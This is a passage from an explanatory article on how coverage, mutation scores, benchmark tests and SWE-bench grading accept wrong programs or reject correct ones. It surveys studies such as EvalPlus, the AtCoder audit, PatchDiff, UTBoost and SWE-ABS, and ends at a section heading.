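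A model then wrote a pool of tests for these programs, and the researchers simulated a tester who selects tests by coverage or mutation score. They drew tests at random and kept each one that increased statement coverage, until the selected tests covered as many statements as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each fault, and did the same for branch coverage and mutation score.

Hamidi and colleagues distinguish two levels of success. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different output from the reference solution. It *detects* the fault if its oracle also rejects the faulty output. For `service_charge`, any test with six people and a bill of at least 10 cents triggers the fault, but such a test doesn't detect it if its expected charge is zero.

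The suites selected by statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, meaning they ran an input that made the code return a wrong answer. The figure was 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score. With all three methods, the suites detected only about 1–2% of the faults, because their checks accepted the wrong answer in roughly 19 out of 20 triggered cases. On the HumanEval faults from GPT-5-mini, the suites triggered around 40% and detected none.

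The researchers then tried to improve the oracles. They kept the inputs that triggered faults, hid the code, and asked a model to work out the expected results from the task description. For suites selected by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The largest increase was from 1% to 28.6%, for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench.

The reported rates for suites selected by statement or branch coverage did not change. Hamidi and colleagues explain that the new checks left the inputs the same, but this was also true of the suites that improved. Without a better explanation, the size of the gain is uncertain. Some of the faults may also not be real, because a program can differ from the reference solution and still be a reasonable answer to an ambiguous prompt.

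### What a reviewer can infer from the scores

High coverage shows only that the tests ran the code. Low coverage is the easiest result to use, because a suite can't find a fault in a line it never runs. A reviewer should read the uncovered lines or ask for tests of them.

A high mutation score is better evidence than high coverage, because it shows that the checks detect small changes in the program's current behaviour. If someone has confirmed that this behaviour is correct, the suite helps protect it from later edits, including those by a coding agent. Reviewers can then spend less time looking for accidental damage to the behaviour that the suite covers.

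If nobody has confirmed that the present behaviour is correct, a suite with the same score may contain tests that would fail if someone fixed a bug. Neither measure can reveal missing code. Suppose the restaurant had also asked for takeaway orders to be exempt from the service charge, and the model had left this rule out. The function would have no code for the rule to cover or mutate, so every score could still be 100%. To find the omission, someone has to compare the tests or the code with the request.

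A mutation score of 95% can't be used as a false-accept rate of 5% in the Bayes calculation above, because mutants imitate small slips, not misunderstandings of the task. Hamidi and colleagues' suites had the highest mutation score their pool of tests could reach, yet they missed about 98% of the hard faults. That figure isn't a general false-accept rate either, because the researchers had removed the easy faults.

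## Wrong programs accepted by benchmark and contest tests

Researchers who study short, self-contained problems have realistic wrong programs to examine and a stricter way of judging them, both of which most teams lack. Many people or models attempt the same problem, each program only turns an input into an answer, and there are often several independent solutions to compare it with.

Some of these problems come from benchmarks such as HumanEval, and others come from programming contests. Contest entrants submit their programs to a website called an *online judge*, which runs them on hidden tests. A program must give the right answers within a time limit, often a few seconds.

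### AlphaCode's extra tests

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described AlphaCode, a model that writes contest programs, and CodeContests, a dataset for training and grading it. Many of the problems came from Codeforces, a contest site that cuts off test cases longer than about 400 characters when displaying them. The researchers could therefore copy only part of each official suite and needed more tests.

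They made new inputs by mutating existing ones, for example by adding to or subtracting from whole numbers and swapping letters in strings. To get the expected output, they ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 agreed. They stopped at 200 new tests per problem or 10 hours of processor time. They also removed any grading problem that didn't have at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different answers between them, since a program that always prints "YES" can pass a suite in which every answer is "YES".

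They then read some accepted programs by hand. APPS, in the table below, is an earlier collection of programming problems.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before the changes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after the changes | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

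Each percentage comes from only 50 programs, one for each of 50 problems that a small version of the model had solved. The fall from 62% to 4% is a drop from 31 programs to two. That is far too large to be chance, but with so few programs, the true share behind the 4% could be as high as about 14%.

Li and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, but they are the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, while *b* in the Bayes calculation above is the share of *wrong* programs that are accepted. The figures therefore depend on the model that wrote the programs as well as on the tests. Here it was a small model with up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass, so a better model's accepted programs should be wrong less often on the same tests.

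The extra tests were less useful against slow programs. After the changes, 42% of the accepted programs gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest. This is probably because changing a digit or swapping two letters in a small input produces another small input, which an inefficient program can handle in time.

### How EvalPlus made HumanEval stricter

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to an existing benchmark, and uses it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+.

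EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing test inputs to generate more inputs that are difficult or unusual. This gives about 30 *seed inputs* per task. Generating thousands this way would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes the rest by *type-aware mutation*, which changes each input according to its data type. It raises or lowers a whole number by one. In a list, it removes, repeats, inserts or replaces an item, and the inserted item may itself be a mutated copy. Each valid result joins the pool and can be mutated again, until there are about 1,000 new inputs.

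Some of the resulting inputs are invalid. For example, subtracting one can produce a zero in a task about positive numbers. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers therefore wrote *contracts*, checks such as `assert n > 0` that an input must satisfy before EvalPlus will use it. EvalPlus then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares their outputs. With this method, called differential testing, nobody has to work out the expected outputs by hand.

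Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer amounted to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    """Return sorted unique common elements for two lists."""
    common_elements = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The third line already gives a correct answer. The last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, which removes repeats but doesn't preserve order. HumanEval's tests include pairs of lists whose common elements are 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4, and the function returns these in the right order by accident. Python's standard implementation stores a small set in a table with eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by eight. Numbers from 0 to 7 therefore come out sorted, but 8 goes in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. EvalPlus produced a test in which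 both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, and the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

HumanEval+ averages 764.1 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in the original. (The original average is higher than the 7.7 given earlier because four tasks compare the program with the reference on random inputs, and Liu and colleagues count each random input as a test.) Liu and colleagues graded 26 models on both versions, and nearly every score fell. The largest relative falls were 19.3% in pass@1 and 28.9% in pass@100. With one attempt per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones.

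The ranking of the models also changed. On the original tests, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2%, and another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, scored 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. Weak tests had therefore misled people about which model to use, as well as about how good the models were.

Running 764 tests for every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing a small subset that would do nearly as well. Each rule kept the original tests. A subset with the same branch coverage as the full suite lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%, and one that killed the same mutants lowered it to 82.9%. The best single rule was to keep tests that together rejected every wrong program written by the *other* models, which lowered the score to 78.7%. Different models evidently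 make some of the same mistakes. Combining all three rules lowered the score to 78.0% with 16 tests per task.

Later work still uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar extension of the MBPP benchmark. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MBPP+ has 378 tasks with about 104 added tests each. But HumanEval+ now finds few mistakes in recent models' code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), five recent models wrote faulty code in 3–12% of first attempts at 24 HumanEval+ tasks. These tasks are clearly described and include worked examples, and the faults were ordinary slips, such as a loop that stops one number too early.

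### Illegal inputs and wrong expected results

A correct program may fail an added test because the input is one it never had to handle or because the expected result is wrong.

A test that called `split_bill(900, 0)`, for example, would crash nearly any sensible version of the function, because it would divide by zero. If the restaurant never has parties of zero, the crash isn't evidence of a fault. Contest problems state such limits explicitly, and an input that breaks them is *illegal*.

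AlphaCode's method did not separately check whether test inputs were legal. Thirty correct solutions can give the same output for an illegal input, perhaps because they all use the standard algorithm, while another correct solution gives a different one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that incorrect test cases were one of the main causes of wrong verdicts in CodeContests. Their example is a problem that asks for an ordering of tasks in which each task comes after those it depends on. The problem statement guarantees that such an order exists. If a mutated input makes two tasks depend on each other, no correct answer exists, and the test compares one meaningless output with another.

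Wang and colleagues had one agent write a program that generates inputs and another write a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input obeys every limit in the problem statement. When the validator rejected an input, the first agent used the validator's explanation to correct the generator. They compared the resulting tests with the old ones on 1.72 million human submissions already labelled right or wrong. The new tests were more accurate, particularly at accepting correct programs, which is consistent with the view that illegal inputs had been causing false rejects.

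A validator can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues checked each one against the sample inputs in the problem statement, which are legal, so a validator that rejects them must be faulty. This check can't catch a validator that accepts illegal inputs because the agent overlooked a limit, and they acknowledge that some illegal inputs still got through. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, went further by having an agent attack its own validator with illegal inputs it might accept and unusual legal inputs it might reject. Expert programmers then inspected a random sample of 600 of the system's test cases and found all of them legal. By the Rule of Three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of illegal test cases is 0.5%.

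The other half of the objection concerns the oracle, and here EvalPlus found errors in HumanEval itself. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions and compared them with the originals, and found 18 defects in a benchmark of 164 tasks. Ten were errors of logic, five were unusual inputs that the solution mishandled, and three were solutions that ran too slowly. The reference for problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, contained this condition:

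```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

HumanEval's original reference solution for checking dates rejects the 31st of any month, including valid dates such as 12-31-1999, because Python evaluates `and` before `or`. None of HumanEval's own tests revealed this error. If EvalPlus had kept that reference solution, its new tests would have failed every program that handled 31 December correctly.

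Using several reference programs helps only if at least some are right. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes an attempt to generate tests for 32,500 contest problems. For 6.62% of them, or about 2,150, every program collected to supply the answers was wrong.

A newly invented problem may have no human solution. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had models write a slow program that tries every possibility, which is easier to get right than a fast one, and used its answers for small inputs. It kept only the faster programs that gave the same answers, then used their majority answer for each large input. If there was no majority, another model chose the answer, and *UniCode* discarded the input if that model couldn't decide. On an existing dataset with known answers, 94.5% of the resulting tests were correct.

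That high score per test is still a weak guarantee for a whole suite, because a program usually has to pass every test, and one wrong expected answer is enough to reject a correct program. If errors at that rate were independent, about 94% of 50-test suites would contain at least one. The errors probably cluster on a few difficult problems, which would leave many more suites without errors.

An easy precaution is to run the suite on a program already known to be correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that suites written by models for HumanEval+ rejected 58–92% of correct programs. After the researchers discarded every suite that rejected a known-correct program, the remaining suites rejected at most 5% of correct programs and still rejected 83–100% of wrong ones. The precaution left them with fewer usable suites, and it requires a correct program to start with.

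### An audit of AtCoder's official tests

The suites discussed so far were substitutes, put together by researchers who didn't have the official tests or who were building a benchmark. Contest organisers are experts at writing tests, so wrong programs should find it much harder to pass their suites. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used programs written by people to check the suites of AtCoder, a contest site.

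The audit covered 106 problems of moderate difficulty and up to 200 accepted C++ submissions for each, for a total of 20,375 programs. A coding agent wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. It could see the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the programs being audited. Five agents each did this, and the main analysis uses OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4.

If an accepted program fails one of the agent's tests, either the program or the test is wrong, and Xie and colleagues couldn't settle the question by asking the official judge, since that was what they were auditing. They used a series of checks instead:

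- Eight accepted solutions by different people supplied the expected output by majority. Disputed cases went to a brute-force program or to a vote among more of the accepted submissions.
- A validator for each problem, which a model had written from the statement alone, had to confirm that the input was legal. The researchers used a validator only if it accepted every official input and rejected an empty one.
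- The failure had to recur when they ran the program again, and a tiny rounding difference in a decimal number didn't count.

Codex's tests produced 729 repeatable failures that the official tests had missed. Checks removed 140 of them, 15 because they were rounding differences and 125 because the expected output was wrong. Of those 125, 123 came from a single problem, where the eight chosen solutions disagreed with most of the 200 accepted submissions. Without the vote among the 200 submissions, the audit would have marked 123 programs wrong for giving the majority answer.

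That left 589 programs, or 2.9% of the sample, that AtCoder had accepted but that fail on a legal input. They were spread over 74 of the 106 problems, and 44 of the programs crashed instead of giving a wrong answer. As a further check, a model wrote fresh solutions without seeing the expected outputs, and these agreed with the expected output in every wrong-answer case. Using all five agents' tests raised the number of wrong programs found to at least 906, or 4.4%.

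The figure of 906 is a minimum partly because the validators removed another 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs. The researchers didn't look for legal inputs that would make those programs fail, so some of them may also be wrong. But the objection about unfair tests was clearly justified, since an audit without validators would have reported more unsupported findings than sound ones.

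Some of the inputs that exposed a fault were tiny. One problem asks for the length of the longest piece of text that occurs twice in a string. For `aa` the answer is 1, because "a" occurs twice, but one accepted program printed 0. It handled the first row of its table in a separate loop that didn't update the best length found. A patient reviewer might have noticed this, and testing the shortest nontrivial example would have revealed it.

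Adding an agent's tests to the official ones is more sensible than replacing the official ones. Xie and colleagues also ran both on 26,682 faulty programs that AtCoder had rejected, leaving out time-limit failures. The official tests caught 93.6%, and most of the programs they missed would have been rejected for slowness. The five agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs caught 82.7%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 programs that the official tests caught. The comparison favours the official tests because they had already rejected every program in the collection, but Xie and colleagues still regard them as the stronger single judge. Generating the extra tests is fairly quick, as Codex typically took about 13 minutes per problem.

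The 2.9% and 4.4% rates can't be applied directly to generated code. Human contestants wrote the programs, and the sample covered only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to those problems. But the rates show that a few of every hundred programs that pass an expert's hidden tests can be wrong, even when each program does one small, precisely specified task.

### Generated programs on harder problems

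The share of accepted programs that are wrong can be much higher when models write them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) submitted generated programs to LeetCode's own online judge after they had passed the hidden tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from contest problems. The judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Bayes' theorem predicts a higher share for hard problems when a model gets them wrong more often, though the tests for those problems may also be weaker.

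Using more tests lowers scores, as *OJBench* (2025) found for every model it graded, but the choice of tests also matters. Zheng and colleagues gave each problem 20 random inputs, 20 designed to expose slow or fragile programs, and 10 small but awkward ones. For OpenAI's o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting, including the 10 awkward inputs lowered the score by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the 20 random ones. Some of that difference could come from wrong expected results, since not all the tests were correct.

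Xie and colleagues compared whole methods on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, which were too recent for the model writing the tests to have seen in training. Of 1,964 programs by various models, 596 passed the sample tests printed with the problems. At least 63 of these, or 11%, gave wrong answers or crashed on other legal inputs. The table gives the share of the 63 that each method exposed with up to 50 inputs per problem.

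| Method | Wrong programs exposed |
|---|---|
| Coding agent | 95% |
| CodeContests+ | 81% |
| EvalPlus-style mutation | 71% |
| AlphaCode-style mutation | 51% |
| Random inputs | 45% |

The researchers had to rebuild the older methods, and the AlphaCode-style mutation had only the sample tests to start from, so the table probably understates what that method can do with better starting tests. The 95% figure also isn't the agent's true detection rate, because the 63 programs include only those that at least one method exposed. A single random input exposed 18% of the programs, compared with 22% for a single input from the agent, but most later random inputs repeated what earlier ones had tested.

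All these methods produce one test suite per problem and run it on every program. Another approach is to read a particular program and design an input to break it. Codeforces contestants do this to each other's programs and call it *hacking*. Shi and colleagues automated this for about 6,000 cases in which a weaker suite's verdict disagreed with the program's correct label.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent that did the same to programs with full marks from the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One program solved a problem involving up to 200,000 cows, each with a strategy for a game, and then ran a leftover loop over each group of cows with the same strategy. The number of steps in the loop grew with the square of the group's size, but the official tests evidently never included a group large enough for this to matter. The agent noticed the loop while reading the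 code and gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time. Random strategies would almost never have produced that input, and a coverage report would have marked the loop as tested because it also runs on small groups.

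## Patches that pass a repository's tests but are wrong

Contest organisers expect both right and wrong programs, so they write tests to tell them apart. Developers who fix a bug in a real project usually have only one fix in mind, and they add tests to confirm that it works and to detect later changes that break it. SWE-bench uses these tests to judge patches that the developers never saw. According to *Probe to Generate* (2026), builders of such benchmarks generally adopt the tests unchanged, without checking how much of the intended behaviour the tests cover.

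One example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Changing its `escape` function, which makes text safe to display on a web page, also required changing code that turns web addresses into links. The developers' tests checked only the output of `escape`, so a patch without the second change passed them all.

Wrong programs are also harder to recognise in real projects than in contests. An issue report may describe only one symptom, and the only trusted solution is usually the gold patch, the human fix that the project merged.

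### Plausible patches in early program repair

Researchers met this problem years before coding agents existed. Early tools for automated program repair, such as GenProg, changed a faulty program, ran its tests and accepted the change if every test passed. GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined those patches. It called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output for every test input, and separately checked whether the patch was *correct*, meaning that it removed the defect.

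GenProg's reported patches included a plausible patch for only 18 of the 55 defects, and a correct patch for just two. Some tests had checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, which signals a normal finish, and had ignored its output.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making the program return or exit early. For instance, if a program crashes while checking its input, deleting the check stops the crash and may make the test pass. Some of these patches removed useful features, and others opened security holes.

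To show how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, with corrected test scripts and new tests that exposed the wrong patches. GenProg then produced no patches, so the better tests kept wrong patches from being accepted but did not lead it to correct ones.

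Human developers rarely delete a feature to make a test pass, so they can manage with tests that an automated tool will pass with a wrong patch. But people make related mistakes. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith et al., 2015) used one set of tests to guide repairs and a separate, independently written set to judge them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) summarises the results. Stronger guiding tests led to patches that did better on the separate tests, at least for the small programs in the study. Patches by novice programmers also *overfitted*, meaning they passed the guiding tests but failed others. Making patches smaller did not eliminate overfitting.

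Wu and colleagues also describe work by Long and Rinard on two later repair tools. Among the patches these tools could produce, those that passed the tests but were wrong outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A tool that accepts the first passing patch will therefore often accept a wrong one, unless it has a good way of deciding which patches to try first.

Coding agents, by contrast, start from a written issue, and on SWE-bench they can't see the tests used to evaluate their patches, so they have less opportunity to overfit. The old failure rates might not apply to them.

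### Running the rest of the project's tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 plausible patches that three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, wrote for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this 500-task subset of SWE-bench by having 93 engineers screen out vague issues and tests that reject correct code.

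Wang and colleagues ran all of the project's test files, not just the edited ones that the SWE-bench grader uses. They ignored failures about coding style, such as stray spaces, and tests that gave inconsistent results on the gold patch. The remaining failures exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%, and correcting for them lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In one of these patches, CodeStory changed how Django encodes data about a visitor's session, but the existing decoding function couldn't read the new output. A test of that function was in a file that the grader never ran.

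### How PatchDiff looks for differences

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find wrong patches that even the full test suite misses. It uses differential testing to compare each patch with the gold patch. It runs the existing tests on both patched versions of the project and records which functions call which. It then chooses up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that reach the changed code through the fewest other functions.

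For each chosen function, GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the relevant code and examples of the calls. It writes ten test files meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other, and gets two attempts to repair tests that fail under both. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times under each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

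The method worked well on a patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had created the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation turned off, and SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which also removed the error. PatchDiff produced a test that turned evaluation off and used the imaginary number *i* as a coordinate. The gold patch correctly raised an error, but CodeStory's patch created the invalid point.

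PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and the full developer suite had missed 83% of these. Wang and colleagues also tried CoverUp, a model-based tool that writes tests to increase coverage, on 133 of the patches. CoverUp produced tests for 40 of them, but none of those tests revealed a difference, while PatchDiff revealed one for 56 of the 133.

### What the differences meant

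Two correct patches can behave differently when the issue doesn't specify the behavior, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 solved the stated problem but broke something else, and six solved it only for some inputs.

In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a certain kind of figure to a file. CodeStory's patch stopped the crash, but one component was empty when the user reloaded the figure. The gold patch kept that component available. It was unclear from the issue which behaviour the user needed. More tests would not settle this, because somebody first has to decide what the software should do.

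If 28.6% of all 260 differing patches are wrong, that is about 74 patches. Another 23 failed the full developer suite without PatchDiff finding a difference, which brings the estimate to about 97 of the 877 patches, or 11%. The agents solved 58.5% of the tasks on average, so errors at this rate inflate their scores by 6.4 percentage points. This figure appears in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives 6.2.

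The 11% includes only patches that were certainly wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. PatchDiff can also miss differences, so both figures could leave out some wrong patches.

A reviewer short of time could start with changes that the issue didn't ask for. In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference came from a change that had no counterpart in the gold patch, compared with only four where it came from an omission. Of the 22 wrong patches, eight were wrong because of an added change.

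### UTBoost and the misread test logs

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also compared agents' patches with the gold patch, but examined the grading software as well as the tests. Its system asks GPT-4o to find where to add tests, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines, and then to write the tests. When an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results, two of the researchers read the tests and both patches to decide whether the original tests were too weak.

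One task was to make Seaborn, another plotting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test had values missing from both *x* and *y*. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists no longer had the same length. The patch failed a new test in which a value was missing only from *x*.

The new tests showed that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate test suites. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches for 23 tasks.

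Other errors came from the program that reads the test logs, not from what the tests checked. It was written for results that fit on one line. When a Django test printed its name on one line and a description with the result on the next, the program recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Correcting this and similar faults changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in both subsets, and showed that 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite should not have passed.

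Counting patches that failed on both grounds only once, the combined totals are 169 wrong patches on Verified and 176 on Lite. Even a team with an excellent test suite can accept wrong code if its software parses the results incorrectly.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens a suite

Boxi Yu, who led the work on UTBoost, also led a more aggressive attempt, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026). It looked for lines that the tests didn't run and for wrong behaviour that they ran but didn't detect. Its system uses GPT-5 and works as follows.

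1. The model reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests, including unusual cases. The gold patch has to pass them all.
2. The model looks for tests that depend too closely on the gold patch, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message or an order that the issue doesn't mention. It loosens these tests and checks that the gold patch still passes.
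3. A technique called *program slicing* finds code connected to the patch. From each changed line, the system traces forwards to lines that use the values set there, and backwards to lines that set the values it uses. It stays within the same function or class to keep the amount of code manageable.
4. A coverage tool reports which of these lines the tests still don't run, and the model writes tests for them.
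5. The model writes up to two mutants of the gold patch. Unlike traditional mutants, which might only change `>` to `>=`, these are plausible attempts at the whole fix that pass the developers' tests but do something wrong.
6. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is really equivalent to the gold patch.
7. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model adds a test that the mutant fails and the gold patch passes. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

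A mutant for Astropy, an astronomy library, shows the kind of mistake that step 5 produces. In one file format, the word "NO" marks a missing value, and the issue was a request for Astropy to accept it in any capitalization. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The developers' tests used only the two forms that worked.

The researchers applied the finished suites to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and at least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

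Most of this effect came from simply asking GPT-5 for more tests. The tests available before the slicing and coverage steps lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Those steps increased the drop to 11.30 points, and the mutants increased it to 14.56.

Harder tasks did not have noticeably better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, the average score fell by 16.46 points. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

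### The Django password example

One of the strengthened tasks involved the part of Django that opens PostgreSQL, a database program, from the command line. The issue asked for Django to start it with Python's `subprocess.run` function and to pass the password in an environment variable (a named setting that one program hands to another) called `PGPASSWORD`. Several agents wrote code like this:

```python
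env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The developers' test used the password `'secret'`, and the code passed it on correctly. But environment variables have to be strings. If the password is the whole number `123456`, without quotation marks, `subprocess.run` stops with an error. The gold patch avoids this by converting the password first:

```python
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
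```

SWE-ABS added a test with an integer password, and 25 patches that lacked the conversion failed it. Line coverage could not have revealed the gap, because the original test already ran every line shown above.

The 25 patches may not all have been wrong. They would crash if a user typed a numeric password without quotation marks, while the gold patch would not. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues describe it, contained nothing about passwords that weren't strings, and a maintainer could reasonably expect users to supply a string. A reviewer using Wang and colleagues' approach might have called these patches undecided.

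Other rejections are easier to defend. The "Save as new" button in Django's admin pages creates a copy of a record, so someone filed an issue asking for it to require permission to add records instead of permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions, so users who could add records but not change them still couldn't see the button, which was the problem the patch was supposed to fix.

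### Whether SWE-ABS rejects correct patches

The 19.78% figure would be too high if the new tests rejected correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the gold patch, despite earlier steps meant to prevent this. For example, one task was to fix a crash that occurred when pytest, a testing tool, tried to display certain data. The gold patch fixed the crash and happened to shorten the output to 42 characters. A new test enforced that limit, so it rejected fixes that kept the usual limit of 240.

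The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Their "false-negative rate" of 10.6% (53 out of 500) is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Leaving out all 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the original 11,041 patches.

The other 501 rejections, almost a quarter of the total, depend on the corrected tests. They come from 45 tasks, an average of about 11 per task, compared with about eight for the other 206 tasks where the tests rejected a patch. The corrected tests are therefore the ones most worth checking again, though the higher average doesn't prove that they are still too strict.

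Two further checks provide limited reassurance. The models' votes on whether a mutant was equivalent to the gold patch agreed with human judgement for 98 of 100 mutants. But mutants start from the gold patch, whereas an agent may solve the issue in a completely different way. The paper's example of an equivalent mutant differs from the gold patch only by lacking a comment, so it would pass any test that the gold patch passes and could never reveal a test that is too strict. SWE-ABS also prompts the model for *wrong* mutants, so the model produces a correct alternative only when it fails to follow its instructions.

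Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories. This supports the view that many rejections were deserved, but the categories did not include "correct" or "undecided", and Wang and colleagues had been unable to judge two thirds of the differing patches they read.

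The result also depends on which model is used to write the tests. On 50 tasks, tests written with GPT-5 lowered the average score by 19.40 points, while those written with GLM-4.7 lowered it by 15.93. It is safer to treat 19.78% as the share of patches that failed stricter tests than as the share that was certainly wrong.

### Comparing the estimates

The table adds an earlier manual check that *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes.

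| Source | Passing patches examined | Evidence against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check in *What's in a Benchmark?* | 251 by SWE-agent with GPT-4, on the full SWE-bench | Human judgement | 12.75% |
| Wang and colleagues, full developer suite | 877 by three agents, on Verified | Failed an existing test | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | The same 877 | Behaved differently from the gold patch | 29.6% |
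| Wang and colleagues, combined estimate | The same 877 | Certainly wrong, estimated from a sample | 11.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 584, on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | Failed a new test | 15.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, rerun of UTBoost's tests | 11,041 by 30 agents, on Verified | Failed a UTBoost test | 0.95% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | The same 11,041 | Failed a new test | 15.2% |
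| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | Failed a new or corrected test | 19.78% |

The two UTBoost rows show how much the rate depends on which patches are counted. The 15.8% covers only tasks on which the new tests had already exposed a weakness, while the 0.95% covers passing patches for every task. The agents in the rerun were also newer. Wu and colleagues warn against averaging rates like these, because they measure different things on different sets of patches.

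The last three rows use the same patches, so the gap between 0.95% and 19.78% must come from the tests. UTBoost used an older model and had no step that generated wrong fixes and then wrote tests to catch them. A low rate from one set of added tests is therefore weak evidence that the accepted patches are correct.

The share of passing patches that are wrong also depends on the agent, as the Bayes calculation above would suggest. When agents had the same basic tools, SWE-ABS rejected 22% of the passing patches by Claude 4.5 Opus and 34% of those by the much weaker GPT-5 nano. But it also rejected only 22% of those by gpt-oss-120b, which solved fewer tasks than GPT-5 nano. This may be because weaker models pass mainly on easy tasks, where there is less to get wrong.

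PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all need a gold patch, which a team doesn't have when it asks an agent to fix a new issue. The team can still run the project's whole test suite, which exposed 7.8% of patches as wrong in the study by Wang and colleagues. To catch the rest, someone has to work out what else the issue requires and either test for it or read the patch. Maintainers may still reject a patch that behaves correctly.

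## Tests that reject correct code

A test suite can also fail a patch that meets the issue's requirements. Often the cause is a test that is *too narrow*, which means it requires an implementation detail that is not in the task description, such as the name of a helper function. Other tests are *too wide* and check behaviour that the description doesn't cover. The terms come from OpenAI, whose February 2026 article on dropping SWE-bench Verified explains an example of each.

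### A function name and two missing issues

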